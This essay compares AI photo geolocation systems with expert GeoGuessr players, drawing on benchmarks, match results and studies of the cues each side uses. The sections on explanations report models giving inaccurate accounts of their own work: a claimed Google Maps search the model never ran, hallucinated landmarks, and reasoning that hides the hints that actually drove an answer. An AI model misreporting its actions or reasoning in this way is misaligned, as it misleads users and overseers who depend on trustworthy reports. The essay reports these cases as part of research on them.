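P(A) / P(B) = e^(b_A − b_B) × e^((w_A1 − w_B1)f₁) × e^((w_A2 − w_B2)f₂) × …

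This has the same form as the Bayesian rule. The first factor corresponds to the prior odds, and each feature multiplies the odds by its own factor. Because training adjusts all the weights together, it can reduce the weight on features that repeat one another, which simply multiplying separate likelihood ratios can't do. The usual training penalty for such a network is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct cell. On average, this penalty is smallest when the network's probabilities match the true ones, so training pushes the network towards the ideal observer for photographs like those it trains on, without anyone having to program Bayes's theorem into it.

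PlaNet took up 377 megabytes, or about 4 bytes for each training photograph. That is too little to store the pictures, so most of what it kept must have been more general. Weyand and colleagues also built a version that used whole albums, which improved the results by 50 per cent. A photograph of a croissant could have been taken anywhere, but if the same album includes the Eiffel Tower, it was probably taken in Paris.

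Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, kept the multiple-choice format and improved almost everything else. Their system, which also beat a leading GeoGuessr professional, worked as follows:

1. **Map cells.** PlaNet's squares ignored borders, although road signs and markings often change there. Haas and colleagues built their cells, which they call geocells, out of administrative districts. They merged small neighbouring districts within a country until each cell had enough training photographs, and split crowded ones around clusters of photographs.

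2. **Contrastive pretraining.** They began with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images with captions. Contrastive training turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, bringing the lists closer together if the two belong together and moving them apart if they don't. Haas and colleagues continued this training with captions they generated themselves, giving the region, the climate or the side of the road on which people drive. Some captions gave the month, to discourage the model from treating all snow as a sign of polar latitudes.

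3. **Distance-smoothed labels.** Under PlaNet's labels, the cell next to the right one was as wrong as a cell on another continent. Haas and colleagues gave every cell i the label

   y_i = e^(−(d_i − d_true)/τ)

   where d_i is the distance from the photograph's true location to the centre of cell i, d_true is the distance to the centre of the correct cell, and τ is 75 km. The correct cell gets 1. A cell whose centre is 75 km farther away gets 0.37, and one 300 km farther away gets 0.02. The training penalty is −Σ y_i log p_i, where p_i is the probability the model gives to cell i, so probability placed nearby still earns some credit.

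4. **A final search.** PIGEON took the five most probable cells and compared the new image with clusters of training photographs inside them. It combined these similarities with the cell probabilities and answered with the location of one training photograph. This brought back the method of Im2GPS, but only after the classifier had narrowed the search.

Haas and colleagues trained PIGEON on 100,000 Street View locations, with four pictures taken in different directions at each. On 5,000 other locations, it named the right country 92 per cent of the time and had a median error of 44 km. They also removed parts of the system one after another to measure each one's contribution. The final search raised the share of guesses within 1 km from 1.3 to 4.8 per cent. Using four views of a place instead of one gave the largest gain, cutting the median error from 131 to 61 km. This fits the theory well,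 since the extra views add cues, although the cues overlap because all four views show the same weather through the same camera.

The same team trained a second model, PIGEOTTO, on ordinary photographs from Flickr and Wikipedia. Its results can be compared with those of the older systems on the 237 test photographs that Hays and Efros chose.

| System | Training or database photographs | Within 200 km | Within 750 km | Within 2,500 km |
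|---|---|---|---|---|
| Im2GPS, original | 6.5 million | 16% | 25% | 50% |
| Im2GPS, improved | 6.5 million | 32% | 35% | 52% |
| PlaNet | 91 million | 38% | 54% | 71% |
| PIGEOTTO | 4.5 million | 63% | 82% | 91% |

PIGEOTTO did far better than PlaNet after training on about a twentieth as many photographs of known location. This is probably due in large part to CLIP, the model it was built on, which had already learned a great deal about the world from captioned images before it was trained on geolocation.

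*GeoArena* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) names Img2Loc as the first geolocation system to use general vision-language models. Img2Loc found similar photographs, as Im2GPS had, and put information about them into the model's prompt. Later researchers found that they could often skip the search. According to Talreja and colleagues, vision-language models with no extra training for the task now roughly match purpose-built systems. In their test, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country in 91 per cent of 500 GeoGuessr scenes, close to the 92 per cent PIGEON achieved on different pictures. The researchers added no training of their own, but the models' developers may have included geolocation exercises in theirs.

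These models choose each fragment of a place name with the same kind of final step that PlaNet used to choose cells, so the odds on "Monterey" against "Malibu" are again a product of many factors. They add knowledge from text. PIGEON could learn from its training pictures that a river was brown, but o3 could also draw on written facts about the Mekong's dams.

### Why precision does not settle the question

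The theory removes one argument for the view that AI geolocation is a new kind of ability. A guess that looks impossible to somebody who sees no useful cues can still come from multiplying many small likelihood ratios and a few large ones, and nothing in that process is new in kind. If a system did beat the ideal observer over many photographs, it would probably be getting information from somewhere else, such as the file's metadata.

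Likelihood ratios can be multiplied for any cue, from a bollard to a pixel pattern that no person could learn to see, so this doesn't establish the continuity view. The correlation figures also leave a question open for that view, because a picture of sand has to contain enough separate evidence to support the answer. Surprising precision alone shows neither that the process is new in kind nor that people could use the cues.

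## Matches against expert players

The simplest way to compare a model with an expert is to have both guess the same locations. A purpose-built system beat a famous professional this way in 2023, and o3 narrowly beat a strong amateur in April 2025. In two comparisons from 2026, mostly with newer models, the best players still did better than the models. Models are unlikely to have got worse since 2023, so the different results must be mostly due to who played and under what rules.

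### Two wins for the machines

PIGEON, the system that chose among map cells, played 458 ordinary online GeoGuessr matches through a browser extension. In this blind experiment, Haas and colleagues found that it beat players at every skill level, up to the Champion Division, the top 0.01 per cent of players. Its errors were larger than in the researchers' own tests because GeoGuessr makes the rounds harder as a match goes on.

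PIGEON then played six games against Trevor Rainbolt and won them all. If the two had been equally good, PIGEON would have done that about once in 64 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But Rainbolt was only one opponent, and although he is the best-known player, he may not be the strongest. PIGEON had also trained on pictures from GeoGuessr, so it could learn the quirks of Google's cameras as well as the landscape. The six games show that a model specialized for GeoGuessr could beat a human expert at it.

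The match against o3 is more interesting in one way, because o3 is a general-purpose model. It played Sam Patterson, the player with the flashcards. Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* gives Patterson's rating as 1188, just short of the top division. o3 was closer in only two of the five rounds, but those two guesses were so good that it won narrowly on points. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes Patterson's report that o3 named all five countries correctly and twice guessed within a few hundred metres of the location. After about 20 rounds of testing, he rated o3 at his own level, Master I, or better.

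Five rounds are far too few to separate two players this close. Patterson ruled out one form of cheating by planting false GPS coordinates in the image files. o3 detected that they pointed to suburban Bangkok while the scene looked like coffee country in the Andes. Web search was a more serious problem. Patterson thought it probably helped o3 in Austria, where o3 mentioned a website that named the town. It seemed to matter less in Ireland, and he found o3 still very capable in the rounds without search.

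o3 also took longer than Patterson, often needing more than four minutes for a guess, while he made most of his in under two, according to a summary from his post reproduced in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Hasnain, 2025). It spent some of that time cropping repeatedly and examining advertisements that had nothing to do with the location. Because o3 had search and extra time, its narrow win is better read as a draw.

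### Naming the country

Patterson was a level below the best players. For GeoRC, the collection of written explanations, Talreja and colleagues used three top players. Radu Casapu, the reigning world champion, named the right country in 97.3 per cent of scenes, Joshua Diao in 96.7 and Tejas Santanam in 90.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the nine models, with 91.2 per cent, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 90.4 and GPT-5 with 88.4. The four small open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) scored between 58 and 69 per cent.

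The players' scores and Gemini's probably cover different sets of scenes. All three players worked on a shared set of 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves. Their percentages correspond to 146, 145 and 135 right answers out of 150, whereas Gemini's corresponds to 456 out of 500. If the shared scenes were easier than the rest, the comparison overstates the players' accuracy relative to Gemini's.

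Sampling error on these figures is about 1 to 2.5 percentage points, so Casapu's six-point lead over Gemini is unlikely to be chance, but Gemini and Santanam are level. Talreja and colleagues seem about right to conclude that humans are still ahead, but that the difference is small and probably depends on the set-up. These results also mean that a general-purpose model had already matched a player in the top 0.01 per cent, at least in naming countries.

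Country accuracy is a crude measure, however, because a guess in the wrong part of Russia counts as correct, while a guess ten kilometres over a border counts as wrong.

### The World Cup rounds

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a more precise comparison in *GeoGuesser Bench*. They took 42 rounds from the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cup grand finals and recorded the better of the two finalists' guesses in each. Then they built an offline copy of Street View around each location and tested 23 vision-language models as agents, which act through software tools and use each result to choose the next action.

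An agent begins a round without a picture. It has to call a tool that turns or tilts the camera, zooms, or moves to the next panorama along the road, and the tool returns a view without Google's street labels. After at most 40 steps, the agent must give the latitude and longitude of its starting point. It has no map or web access.

GeoGuessr doesn't publish its scoring rule, so Mao and colleagues used a more exact version of the curve given earlier, which players and other researchers had worked out:

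S(d) = 5,000 × e^(−10d/D)

Here d is again the error in kilometres. D is the diagonal of the smallest rectangle of latitude and longitude that contains the whole map, which for the world map is 14,917 km. The score therefore halves with every 1,034 km of error. Solving for d turns a score back into a distance:

d = −(D/10) × ln(S/5,000)

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, which corresponds to a guess 207 km from the true location (distance = −1,492 × ln(points/5,000)). The better finalist in each round averaged 4,770 points, which corresponds to 70 km.

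Each of these distances is the error that would produce the average score if every round had the same error, which can differ a lot from the average error. For example, a player with 41 perfect guesses and one 10,000 km miss would average 4,881 points, which converts to 36 km, but their average error would be 238 km. Opus 4.8's median score was 4,923, or about 23 km, so a few bad rounds account for most of its deficit.

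#### Checking for memorized rounds

Millions of people can watch these finals online, so a model's training data might include the locations and the answers. To check, Mao and colleagues chose 80 other Street View locations that had not appeared in public competition. If models had memorized the broadcasts, they should do unusually well on the finals, and those that had memorized more should rank higher on the finals than on the new locations.

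Nineteen of the 23 models scored higher on the new locations than on the finals. The models ranked in almost the same order on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 would mean exactly the same order). Opus 4.8 scored 4,550 on the new set, about 200 points higher than on the finals.

The check can't exclude a small effect from memory. Finals may use harder places, so memory could have helped a little without raising the scores above those on the new set. The check also covers only memory of the broadcasts. A model's training data could have included ordinary photographs of the towns in either set, just as a player could have visited them.

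### What the rules did to the scores

The finalists had one minute for each round. The agents had no time limit, only a limit of 40 steps, but the strongest agents made little use of this apparent advantage on these rounds. Opus 4.8 took about 13 steps on average and moved along the road about three times.

Moving may even have hurt Opus 4.8's performance. When Mao and colleagues removed the movement tools, its score on the finals rose from 4,352 to 4,646, which corresponds to an error of about 110 km and closes 70 per cent of the gap to the finalists. It scored 4,594 when they allowed 80 steps instead, and 4,551 when they added web search. All three scores are higher than the headline figure of 4,352, which has a standard error of 128 points. The headline figure therefore probably understates the model's ability a little, though choosing the highest of several results after the fact would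 overstate it.

Web search, which made the result of Patterson's match less clear, did not reliably help the models here. It raised the scores of seven of the 13 models on the finals but only four on the new locations. Gemini 3.5 Flash spent so many steps searching that it scored zero in all 42 finals rounds.

Rounds without an answer distort the results most. Agents got zero for saying "I do not know", for running out of steps before giving coordinates, and for technical errors. Across all 23 models, 46 per cent of the finals rounds scored zero. Any guess scores something, so guessing is always better than declining, and the instructions described the scoring rule.

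| Player | Average, all 42 rounds | Equivalent distance | Rounds scored zero | Average on the other rounds | Equivalent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two finalists | 4,770 | 70 km | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4,352 | 207 km | 2 | 4,570 | 134 km |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4,306 | 223 km | 4 | 4,760 | 74 km |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,815 | 404 km | 7 | 4,578 | 132 km |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,821 | 854 km | 18 | 4,937 | 19 km |
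| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 594 | 3,179 km | 37 | 4,987 | 4 km |

Claude Fable 5 looks mediocre when scored on all 42 rounds, but better than the finalists when scored only on the 24 it answered. The second comparison is unfair because the unanswered rounds were probably harder. An agent that keeps walking and answers only once it finds a street sign will score almost full marks on the rounds it finishes. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have done this in the five rounds it finished.

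By the table's figures, Fable 5 would have needed to average about 4,550 on its 18 missing rounds, or an error of about 140 km, to match the finalists' 4,770 overall. Opus 4.8 averaged slightly more than 4,550 on the 40 rounds it answered. So Fable 5 was quite possibly good enough at geolocation to match the finalists, and lost because it managed its steps badly. Opus 4.8, however, would have reached only 4,590 overall even with perfect scores in its two missing rounds.

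Other parts of the benchmark also suggest that agents lose many points through poor exploration. In one set of tasks, agents had to name the street, city, state or country, and the best models were right 62.5 per cent of the time. In another, they had to find, read or count objects out of sight of the starting point, and no model scored above 35 per cent. Neither set includes human results. Mao and colleagues also classified the failures of four of the weaker models. On the finals rounds, 78 per cent of these failures involved bad navigation, and 14 per cent involved errors in seeing or recognizing things.

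The human score is also distorted, in the players' favour, because it takes the better of the two finalists' guesses in each round, which no single player could have chosen in advance. If each finalist scored 4,900 in nine rounds out of ten and 3,000 in the tenth, each would average 4,710. If their bad rounds were independent, the better guess would average 4,881, a gain of 171 points. Finalists tend to struggle with the same hard places, so the true gain is probably smaller. But Opus 4.8 without movement was only 124 points behind, so the published scores don't show whether a single finalist would have beaten it.

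The lack of a map is too small a disadvantage to explain a gap of 418 points. Players put a pin on a map and can compare the bend of a road with what they see, while a model has to produce coordinates from memory. If this adds 20 km to the model's error, an otherwise perfect guess loses about 67 points, which could decide a close match between two good players.

Finalists also play to beat an opponent, so their guesses may not be their best estimates. 444.hu's *Magyar győzelem a Geoguessr-világbajnokságon* (2026) describes a round from this year's final in Berlin, which Szabolcs Attila Debre won against the French player Blinky. The game showed them a dirt road between a marsh and a fishing lake, somewhere in the former Soviet Union, and did not let them move or look around. Debre put his pin in the middle of Belarus. He knew the game has no locations there, but he chose it as a hedge because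 it lies between Ukraine and the Baltic states. The hedge worked because Blinky guessed farther from the true place, though the measure in GeoRC would count Debre's guess as a wrong country.

A hedge like this can lower a player's average score. If two places 1,000 km apart are equally likely, picking one earns 5,000 points half the time and 2,560 the other half, for an average of 3,780. A pin halfway between them always earns about 3,580. A player who mainly needs to avoid a low score may still prefer the midpoint, so the finalists might have scored slightly higher if they had been playing only for points.

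Street View helps both players and models in ways that are hard to separate. Casapu and his colleagues list the camera car, picture quality and the extent of Google's coverage among their cues, and a model can learn these cues from the same pictures. Part of the finalists' lead may come from this kind of knowledge, which would not help them with a private photograph.

### Ordinary players

The results look very different when the humans are not experts. *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,200 Street View locations within two miles of the centres of 100 cities, ranging from New York to Inuvik in northern Canada. In the main test, a model could take eight actions, such as turning the camera or moving forward, with the last reserved for its guess.

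For comparison, six undergraduate volunteers, some beginners at GeoGuessr and some intermediate players, played 380 rounds on subsets of the same locations. They used the same interface and described their reasoning aloud as they played.

| Player | Mean error | Median error | Right country | Right city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six volunteers together | 2,754 km | 996 km | 37% | 7% |
| Volunteer with the smallest mean error | 1,720 km | | 47% | 4% |
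| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2,181 km | 688 km | 52% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 1,099 km | 5 km | 70% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 900 km | 182 km | 81% | 35% |

These were mostly small, cheap models, and the better ones did far better than every volunteer. The models' lead was less consistent than it appears in the table. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a larger mean error than the volunteers when it received four fixed views of each place instead of choosing its own. It also did worse than the volunteers when the researchers removed the limit on actions.

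Gemini 3.0 Flash's median error of 5 km needs careful interpretation because every location was close to a city centre. Naming the right city therefore almost guaranteed an error of only a few kilometres. Gemini named the right city in 50.1 per cent of rounds, just enough to bring its median down to that level. GPT-5 Mini did so in less than half of rounds and had a median error of 182 km, although its mean error was smaller than Gemini's and it named the right country more often.

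Models that can read many scripts also have an advantage on city streets. A shop sign in Thai or Bengali reveals the country to anyone who recognizes the writing, and sometimes it includes the name of the town. A beginner who can't read the sign misses this cue, even though using it takes no skill in judging landscapes. A traveller who knew the same scripts would have the same advantage as the models.

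The human data are also limited. Judging by the standard errors, two of the six volunteers played only about ten rounds each, and one played more than a third of all the rounds. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that the volunteers' results varied widely and say the results support only the claim that models now outperform non-experts.

That claim is well supported, but it is little evidence of a difference in kind, because the gap between the volunteers and the champions is much larger than the gap between the champions and the models. The volunteers named the right country 37 per cent of the time, while GeoRC's three players did so between 90 and 97 per cent of the time. The two groups saw different pictures, so the exact gap is not very meaningful, but its size fits the earlier argument about Rainbolt that practice alone can make a person far better than a beginner.

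### Newer models and other photographs

None of these matches included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, which are newer than the models in the tables. The experts' lead over Opus 4.8 was small enough that one more generation of models could erase it. If the main problem is failing to answer, managing the 40 steps better might fix that without any new geographical knowledge.

In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested the claim for Bellingcat in October, in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* They found big improvements and concluded that humans remain key. Their conclusion is useful because they do geolocation for a living, but it doesn't show whether a model or an expert would win a match. An investigation might still need a person to check the answer, even if the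 model could make the better first guess.

All the scored matches against strong players used Street View. None compared a model with a surfer at identifying a beach, or with a geologist at placing a photo of bare rock, the kinds of photos that made people suspect a new kind of ability. No match gave a team of experts days to work on one picture.

The matches don't directly test the second meaning of "qualitatively new", which requires a model to outperform the best expert even when the expert has ample time. But they are evidence that the models in GeoGuesser Bench don't meet that standard, at least on Street View. Finalists with one minute beat every agent over the 42 rounds, and they would presumably have done better with an hour. Correcting for the use of the better of two guesses makes this result less certain, but only a much larger correction would give the models a wide lead. PIGEON's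 six wins over Rainbolt don't show that it meets the standard either, because a system that beats one player might not keep its lead over a team with unlimited time.

Experts can locate difficult photographs when they have enough time. Talreja and colleagues cite Frederick Cook, who claimed to have made the first ascent of Denali, in Alaska, in 1906 and offered a photograph of the summit as proof. In a study published in 1956, Washburn traced the photograph to a different mountain. In a match that properly tested the second meaning, people would get this kind of problem, with maps and enough time to use them, and a current model would get the same photograph.

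## Whether systems and experts rely on the same cues

A model and an expert can identify the same country from different cues. The expert might recognise a bollard while the model picks up the colour of the soil, and both would get the same score. According to the continuity view, people and models use the same kinds of cues, so testing that view requires finding out how each reached the answer. Researchers have asked both to explain their answers, and have altered pictures to see whether the models' answers change.

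### Comparing written explanations

For GeoRC, Talreja and colleagues had the three champions name countries and write reasoning chains for 500 Street View scenes. All three covered 150 of the scenes, which brings the total to 800 chains. The champions were told to describe visible features and say where in the world each one occurs, so that a reader who didn't know the cue could check it. They mostly cited infrastructure, such as poles and bollards, followed by vegetation and architecture. The nine models were prompted to act as professional GeoGuessr players and list the evidence for their guesses.

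A separate language model then measured how far each chain overlapped with an expert's. It gave each of the model's points a score from 0 to 100 for how well it matched anything the expert had written, and the average of these scores is the precision. Scoring each of the expert's points against the model's chain in the same way gives the recall. The two combine into the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

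Suppose an expert makes five points and a model makes four, two of which match the expert's perfectly and two not at all. Precision is then 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is about 44%. Points match if they cite the same evidence, even if the model and the expert draw different conclusions from it. For example, white lines at the edge of a road count as a match when one connects them with Africa and the other with the Middle East.

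The F1 scores below are averages over all the chains, so they don't follow exactly from the other two columns.

| Chain compared with an expert's | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the expert's own chain | 97.5 | 98.5 | 97.9 | |
| Another expert's chain | 55.1 | 65.4 | 56.7 | 90–97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 43.7 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 91% |
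| GPT-5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 42.3 | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.2 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.0 | 48.3 | 29.1 | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 22.3 | 36.9 | 24.0 | 58% |
| Language model told the place but not shown the picture | 27.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 | |
| Expert's chain for a different scene | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | |

Experts scored only about 57 when compared with one another, because none of them listed every cue that would help. The language model that was given the city and country but not the picture scored about 18, just by listing what such places usually look like. GPT-4.1 scored about two-thirds of the way from 18 to 57. The small open-weight models scored little higher than the model without the picture, although they identified the right country more than half the time.

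The larger models fall short of the experts mostly because they leave out evidence that experts cite. When two experts are compared, the choice of which one serves as the reference is arbitrary, so their precision and recall are both best read as about 60. Gemini 3 Pro's precision is 52, but its recall is only 38. The evidence it cites is fairly often what an expert would cite, but it misses many of the expert's points.

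Of the five large models, GPT-4.1 gives the most expert-like explanations, as measured by F1 score, but has the lowest country accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro names the right country in 90 per cent of scenes despite having the lowest F1 score. Either Gemini 3 Pro uses cues that the experts don't mention, or the quality of an explanation has little to do with the accuracy of the guess.

The comparison also favours the experts somewhat, because they occasionally used the on-screen compass, which the models didn't have. A small language model did the scoring, and its scores for a single chain differed from human graders' by about 12 points on average. Random errors of that size would largely average out over 800 chains, but a consistent bias would not.

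### Mistakes in the explanations

Talreja and colleagues found that the models tend to jump to a location and then justify it, whereas the experts consider several places that fit a cue and narrow them down. The paper describes four kinds of mistakes that result from the models' approach.

Geographic misattribution means treating a widespread feature as unique to one country. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified a white roadside post with an orange reflector as the standard German design and answered Germany, but the road was in Czechia. A hallucination is a description of something that the picture doesn't show. Given a scene of fields in India, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a distant factory as a sugar company's plant at Nag Hammadi, in Egypt.

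In one case of false tool use, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed a particular street in a Ukrainian village. It had no access to any tools, though the scene was in Ukraine. Axiomatic irrelevance covers claims that are true almost everywhere, such as Llama 3.2's statement that a blue sky with white clouds fits the climate of Victoria, which it made about a picture that was taken in Australia.

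The models also overlook small and distant objects. In a scene from Panama, an expert noticed yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge. In Norway, an expert used snow poles far down the road and barely visible dashes along its edge. In Brazil, an expert used the black back of a distant sign. Even the best models failed to mention these details, and most of the cues they did cite took up a large part of the image.

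One likely cause is that the models lose fine detail when they convert a picture into numbers. To test the effect of lower resolution on the open-weight model Gemma 3, Talreja and colleagues shrank a picture from 2,880 by 1,546 pixels to 256 by 256. A person could still see the power lines, but Gemma's guess moved from North Dakota to Kharkiv in Ukraine.

### Different cues or poor descriptions

The low overlap could mean that the models use different cues from the experts, or that they use much the same cues but describe them badly.

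Models certainly do sometimes describe their evidence poorly. Gemini did not find the Ukrainian village on Google Maps, so something else must have led it to Ukraine. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) provides better evidence from a different kind of task. Models had to describe 209 picture puzzles and then try to solve them, and another language model checked the descriptions against versions that people had verified. Claude Opus 5 described about 179 of the puzzles correctly and solved 91 per cent of those. By subtraction, it also solved about 27 of the 30 it had described incorrectly. The older GPT-4o solved only about 2 of its 16 incorrectly described puzzles.

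Opus 5 therefore probably used details that its descriptions omitted or got wrong. The checking model disagreed with human judges on about 6 per cent of Opus 5's descriptions, so some of the 30 descriptions may have been good enough. But 6 per cent is only about 13 puzzles, too few to account for the result.

In geolocation, a model's written reasoning is also a poor guide to the quality of its answers. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 861 clues to 310 images from videos in which people explain step by step how they located them. They scored each model's written reasoning by how many of these clues it included, giving more weight to the more useful ones. The correlation between this score and the quality of the answers ranged from about 0.12 to 0.39, depending on the model, so the score accounted for at most about 15 per cent of the variation in quality.

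GPT-5 had the weakest correlation. On YouTube images, with web search and low reasoning effort, its text scored 0.18 out of 1 for using the clues, compared with 0.70 for o3. Yet its answers scored 82 per cent, slightly higher than o3's 77. Qian and colleagues point out that GPT-5 shows users only a summary of its reasoning, so a clue missing from the text may still have influenced the answer.

The same research also suggests that models miss or underweight some cues that humans use. When the researchers added one to three of the clues to the question, the answers generally improved, though GPT-4o's sometimes got worse. The added clues would have helped little if the models had already found them and weighed them properly.

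A system's explanations can also look better without any improvement in how it locates photos. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes GeoSkill, a system that draws on a structured library of geographical skills. Its developers measured its recall on GeoRC at 63, about the same as the experts'. The library may have improved how the system locates photos, but it also gives the system more of the right things to write in its explanations.

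Research on language models in general gives further grounds to distrust the reasons they state. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so about 39 per cent of the time.

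METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued later that year that written reasoning can still be highly informative, especially when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. Models may not need written reasoning to name a country. Astral Codex Ten mentions a benchmark called DeepGuessr on which models that answer without long reasoning did almost as well as those that use it. A more direct check would be to look for the answer inside the model before it writes any reasons. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) is about ways to decode answers that a model reaches this early. These methods might show whether a geolocation model had picked Norway before it mentioned any cues.

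A bad explanation is therefore weak evidence of an unfamiliar process. The missed snow poles are better evidence of a difference, because a model can't use a detail that it never took in. But they suggest that models fail to use cues that people use, not that models use cues that people can't.

### Changing the picture

Researchers can test which cues a model uses by altering the picture, without relying on the model's explanations, which can be unreliable. If hiding the road signs changes the answer, the signs mattered, regardless of what the model wrote about them.

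*From Pixels to Places* (2025) ran a test of this kind on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by hiding the visible writing in street pictures, including signs, shop names and number plates. The models' accuracy at naming the city fell by 22 to 28 per cent, and their median errors grew by more than 100 km. So both models relied heavily on writing, which is the cue that untrained players look for first.

Covering part of a picture also removes whatever else was there and leaves an unnatural patch. *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (2026) allows for this by comparing two edited versions of a picture. One has its text, vehicles, vegetation or sky removed and the gap filled, and the other has the same number of pixels removed at random. If removing the vegetation lowers a model's accuracy much more than the random removal does, the vegetation itself must have mattered.

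Even with this control, removing one cue at a time can underestimate each cue's importance. *GeoCloak* (2026) describes a photograph that a model correctly placed in Columbus, Ohio. When the researchers removed the main cue in the model's explanation, it still answered Columbus and gave a new explanation based on the remaining cues. The original explanation may still have been true, because if a picture contains more evidence than the answer needs, a system or person weighing all of it properly will often give the same answer after losing any one piece.

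Adding a misleading cue had a larger effect. When the researchers put a plaque to José Martí, the Cuban national hero, into the Columbus photograph, the model changed its answer to Coral Gables, next to Miami, and changed its explanation to match. The model gave the plaque more weight than everything in the picture that pointed to Ohio. Linking the plaque to the Miami area is an ordinary inference for anyone who knows where many Cuban Americans live.

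The most dramatic result of this type comes from GeoGuesser Bench, but it's harder to interpret. Mao and colleagues cut every view that 13 agents received down to its top or bottom half. Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98 per cent of its usual score, GPT-5.5 kept 52 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 33 per cent. The agents could tilt the camera to recover what they had lost, and every model tilted towards the missing half more often than away from it. Opus 4.8 may therefore have kept its score by recovering the missing cues, or it may find so many cues that half of them are enough.

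Tilting used up steps, and the share of rounds that reached the step limit without an answer rose from 19 per cent to between 28 and 30 per cent. The weaker agents may therefore have lost points because they ran out of steps, while Opus 4.8 may have seen most of the scene anyway.

In rounds where Opus 4.8 had full views but could not move, it typically looked at only 31 per cent of the sphere around the camera and never tilted up or down. It could do this because signs, road markings, vegetation and house fronts mostly lie near the horizon. Mao and colleagues note that people viewing panoramas also favour the horizon. This mildly supports the continuity view, since a model and a person can look at the same part of a scene and notice different things.

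A more direct test would give expert players the same altered pictures. If hiding the vegetation made experts and models fail on the same scenes, both would almost certainly be using it in similar ways.

### Experts who cannot explain themselves

Human experts don't always know how they reach their answers either. In one clip that Astral Codex Ten discusses, Trevor Rainbolt locates a picture that is "literally just blue". He attributes one such guess to luck and admits it would look like cheating out of context. He says he could "never explain" how he got another, though he acts as if he had used some skill.

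Selection could account for much of this. Someone who recorded 10,000 rounds, with a one in 1,000 chance of an astonishing hit in each, would get about ten such clips. But an unexplained skill is also plausible. Rainbolt has seen an enormous number of Street View pictures, and the cameras differ in how they render colour. He could have learned what the sky looks like in one country's pictures without putting it into words.

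The usual example of such a skill is sorting day-old chicks by sex, which professionals do at a glance after long training and find hard to explain. In a 1987 study, Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar showed 18 pictures to people with no experience, who did slightly better than chance. After the researchers told them where to look and which shape to look for, the beginners' accuracy on the pictures rose to about the level of a group of experts.

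This is a useful precedent for geolocation because the deciding cue was simple, and people could use it as soon as somebody had isolated it. If the cues behind a model's unexplained guesses also turned out to be simple and usable by people, they would fit the continuity view.

People can also give confident reasons that are wrong. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by working out a plausible reason, much as an outside observer would. Turpin's models did something very similar when they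 favoured answer (A) and gave other reasons for it.

An inability to explain a guess doesn't distinguish models from people, but the models' explanations also seem to go wrong by describing things that aren't in the picture. The shoppers were mistaken about their reasons, but the stockings they described were on the table. Gemini described a factory in Egypt when given a photo of a field in India. Experts' explanations are more useful because a reader can check them against the picture, even if they leave out what the expert knows but can't put into words.

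### Eyesight and "higher fidelity"

Two sets of tests from 2026 suggest that models see pictures less accurately than people do, contrary to what the phrase "human pattern detection at higher fidelity" implies. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contains 85 picture problems that require repeated looking, such as following a rope through its crossings or counting separate fields in an aerial photograph. Three people solved 96 per cent of them on average, taking about half a minute on each. GPT-5.5 did best of the models, solving nine (10.6 per cent), while Claude Fable 5 solved three and Claude Opus 4.8 solved two. With no picture at all, GPT-5.5 still solved two.

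Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to the maximum improved its accuracy only from 2.4 to 10.6 per cent, while the cost per problem rose almost a hundredfold. In tasks that required listing what lay along a path, the models usually went wrong within the first step or two, and none completed a path correctly. Agents that could write and run their own image-processing code solved between 25 and 51 per cent of the problems, but they took 12 to 15 minutes on each and often failed to notice obvious mistakes made by their code.

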